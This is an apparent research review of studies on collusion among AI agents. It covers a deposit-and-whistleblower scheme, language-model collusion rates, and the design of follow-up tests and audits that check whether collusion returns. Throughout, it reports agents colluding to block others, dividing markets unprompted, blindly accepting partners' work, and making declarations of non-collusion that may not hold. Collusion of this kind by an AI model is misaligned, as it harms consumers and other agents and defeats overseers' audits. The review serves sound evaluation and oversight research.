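In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make collusion unstable by paying agents to report it. Every agent pays a deposit *D* when it joins. If one of *n* colluders reports the others before they do damage, it receives their deposits, a gain of (*n* − 1)*D*.

The main simulation ran each condition 1,000 times, with ten agents and 1,000 time steps per run. When two agents blocked the others, the group completed 62.3% of its tasks. With one whistleblower, it completed 70.5%, the same as without collusion. But the experimenters specified that there would be a whistleblower, so these runs show what happens after a report, not how reliably agents choose to make one.

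Liu and colleagues examined that choice with language models. DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded at a rate of 63% with a deposit of 1,000. Without the reward for reporting, its rate was 53% at a deposit of 4,000, higher than at smaller deposits. The paper calls this a "collusion rebound", but the comparison is between separate runs with different deposits, so it doesn't show collusion returning over time. Liu and colleagues applied the rules from the moment agents joined and never removed them during a run.

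Their own theory gives a reason to test longer runs. To guarantee that reporting pays more than colluding, they require

*D* ≥ *M* · *u* / 2,

where *M* is the total number of tasks and *u* is the profit per task. The gains from collusion grow with every task, while each agent pays its deposit only once. With 1,000 tasks worth 100 each and no costs, the bound is 50,000, far above the deposit of at least 2,000 that the paper recommends. The bound assumes that two colluders take all the tasks, so smaller deposits can work in practice. But a deposit that deters collusion over 1,000 steps may not deter it over 10,000.

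### Designing a follow-up test

A good follow-up can reuse Cahyono's design. At the end of the main test, the researcher saves every treated run and continues it twice, once with the intervention and once without. Fresh untreated agents play for the same number of episodes. If the behaviour returns faster in the treated agents than it forms in the fresh ones, some of it probably survived in the treated agents' memory or weights.

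During the test, the agents should keep learning in whatever way they will after deployment. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' study, re-matched sellers returned to collusion only when they could learn again. Luo and colleagues tested PROVE four episodes beyond its training length, but with fixed weights. If an owner later trained the same model on the game's original score, the training would again reward blind acceptance. A follow-up could count how many updates it takes for collusion to return.

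The time the behaviour takes to form in the untreated arm helps to set the length of the test. If it takes six episodes on average, five are clearly too few, and 30 would be a more sensible minimum. The test should also outlast the agents' memory of the intervention. The clearest way to report the results is to give the share of runs in which the behaviour has returned by each episode. A run that ends without a relapse counts only as "none by episode 30", because the behaviour might have returned later.

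The same harm can also return in another form. Sellers that can no longer raise prices together might divide customers between them, and Cahyono cites earlier work in which language-model firms divided markets without being told to. A price index could miss this, so an evaluator should also measure what consumers lose. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing method for cooperative agents, similarly measures the damage to the group's original objective and looks for collusive actions instead of talk about colluding. Liu and colleagues' agents declared in a demonstration with physical robots that they would not collude, but such a declaration is not evidence of what an agent will do later.

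Cahyono searched for other misconduct in ten GPT-6-Luna histories. Colluding agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partner (0 of 60 answers), and they accepted work in only 2 of the 27 cases where they had been told it might be wrong. He also gave them a new rule that they could follow, which was to accept work only if the partner quoted the last line of its test output. They never broke this rule, but they had only five chances to, because the partner nearly always quoted the line. Even if those five chances were independent, the exact confidence interval for the violation rate would reach 52%.
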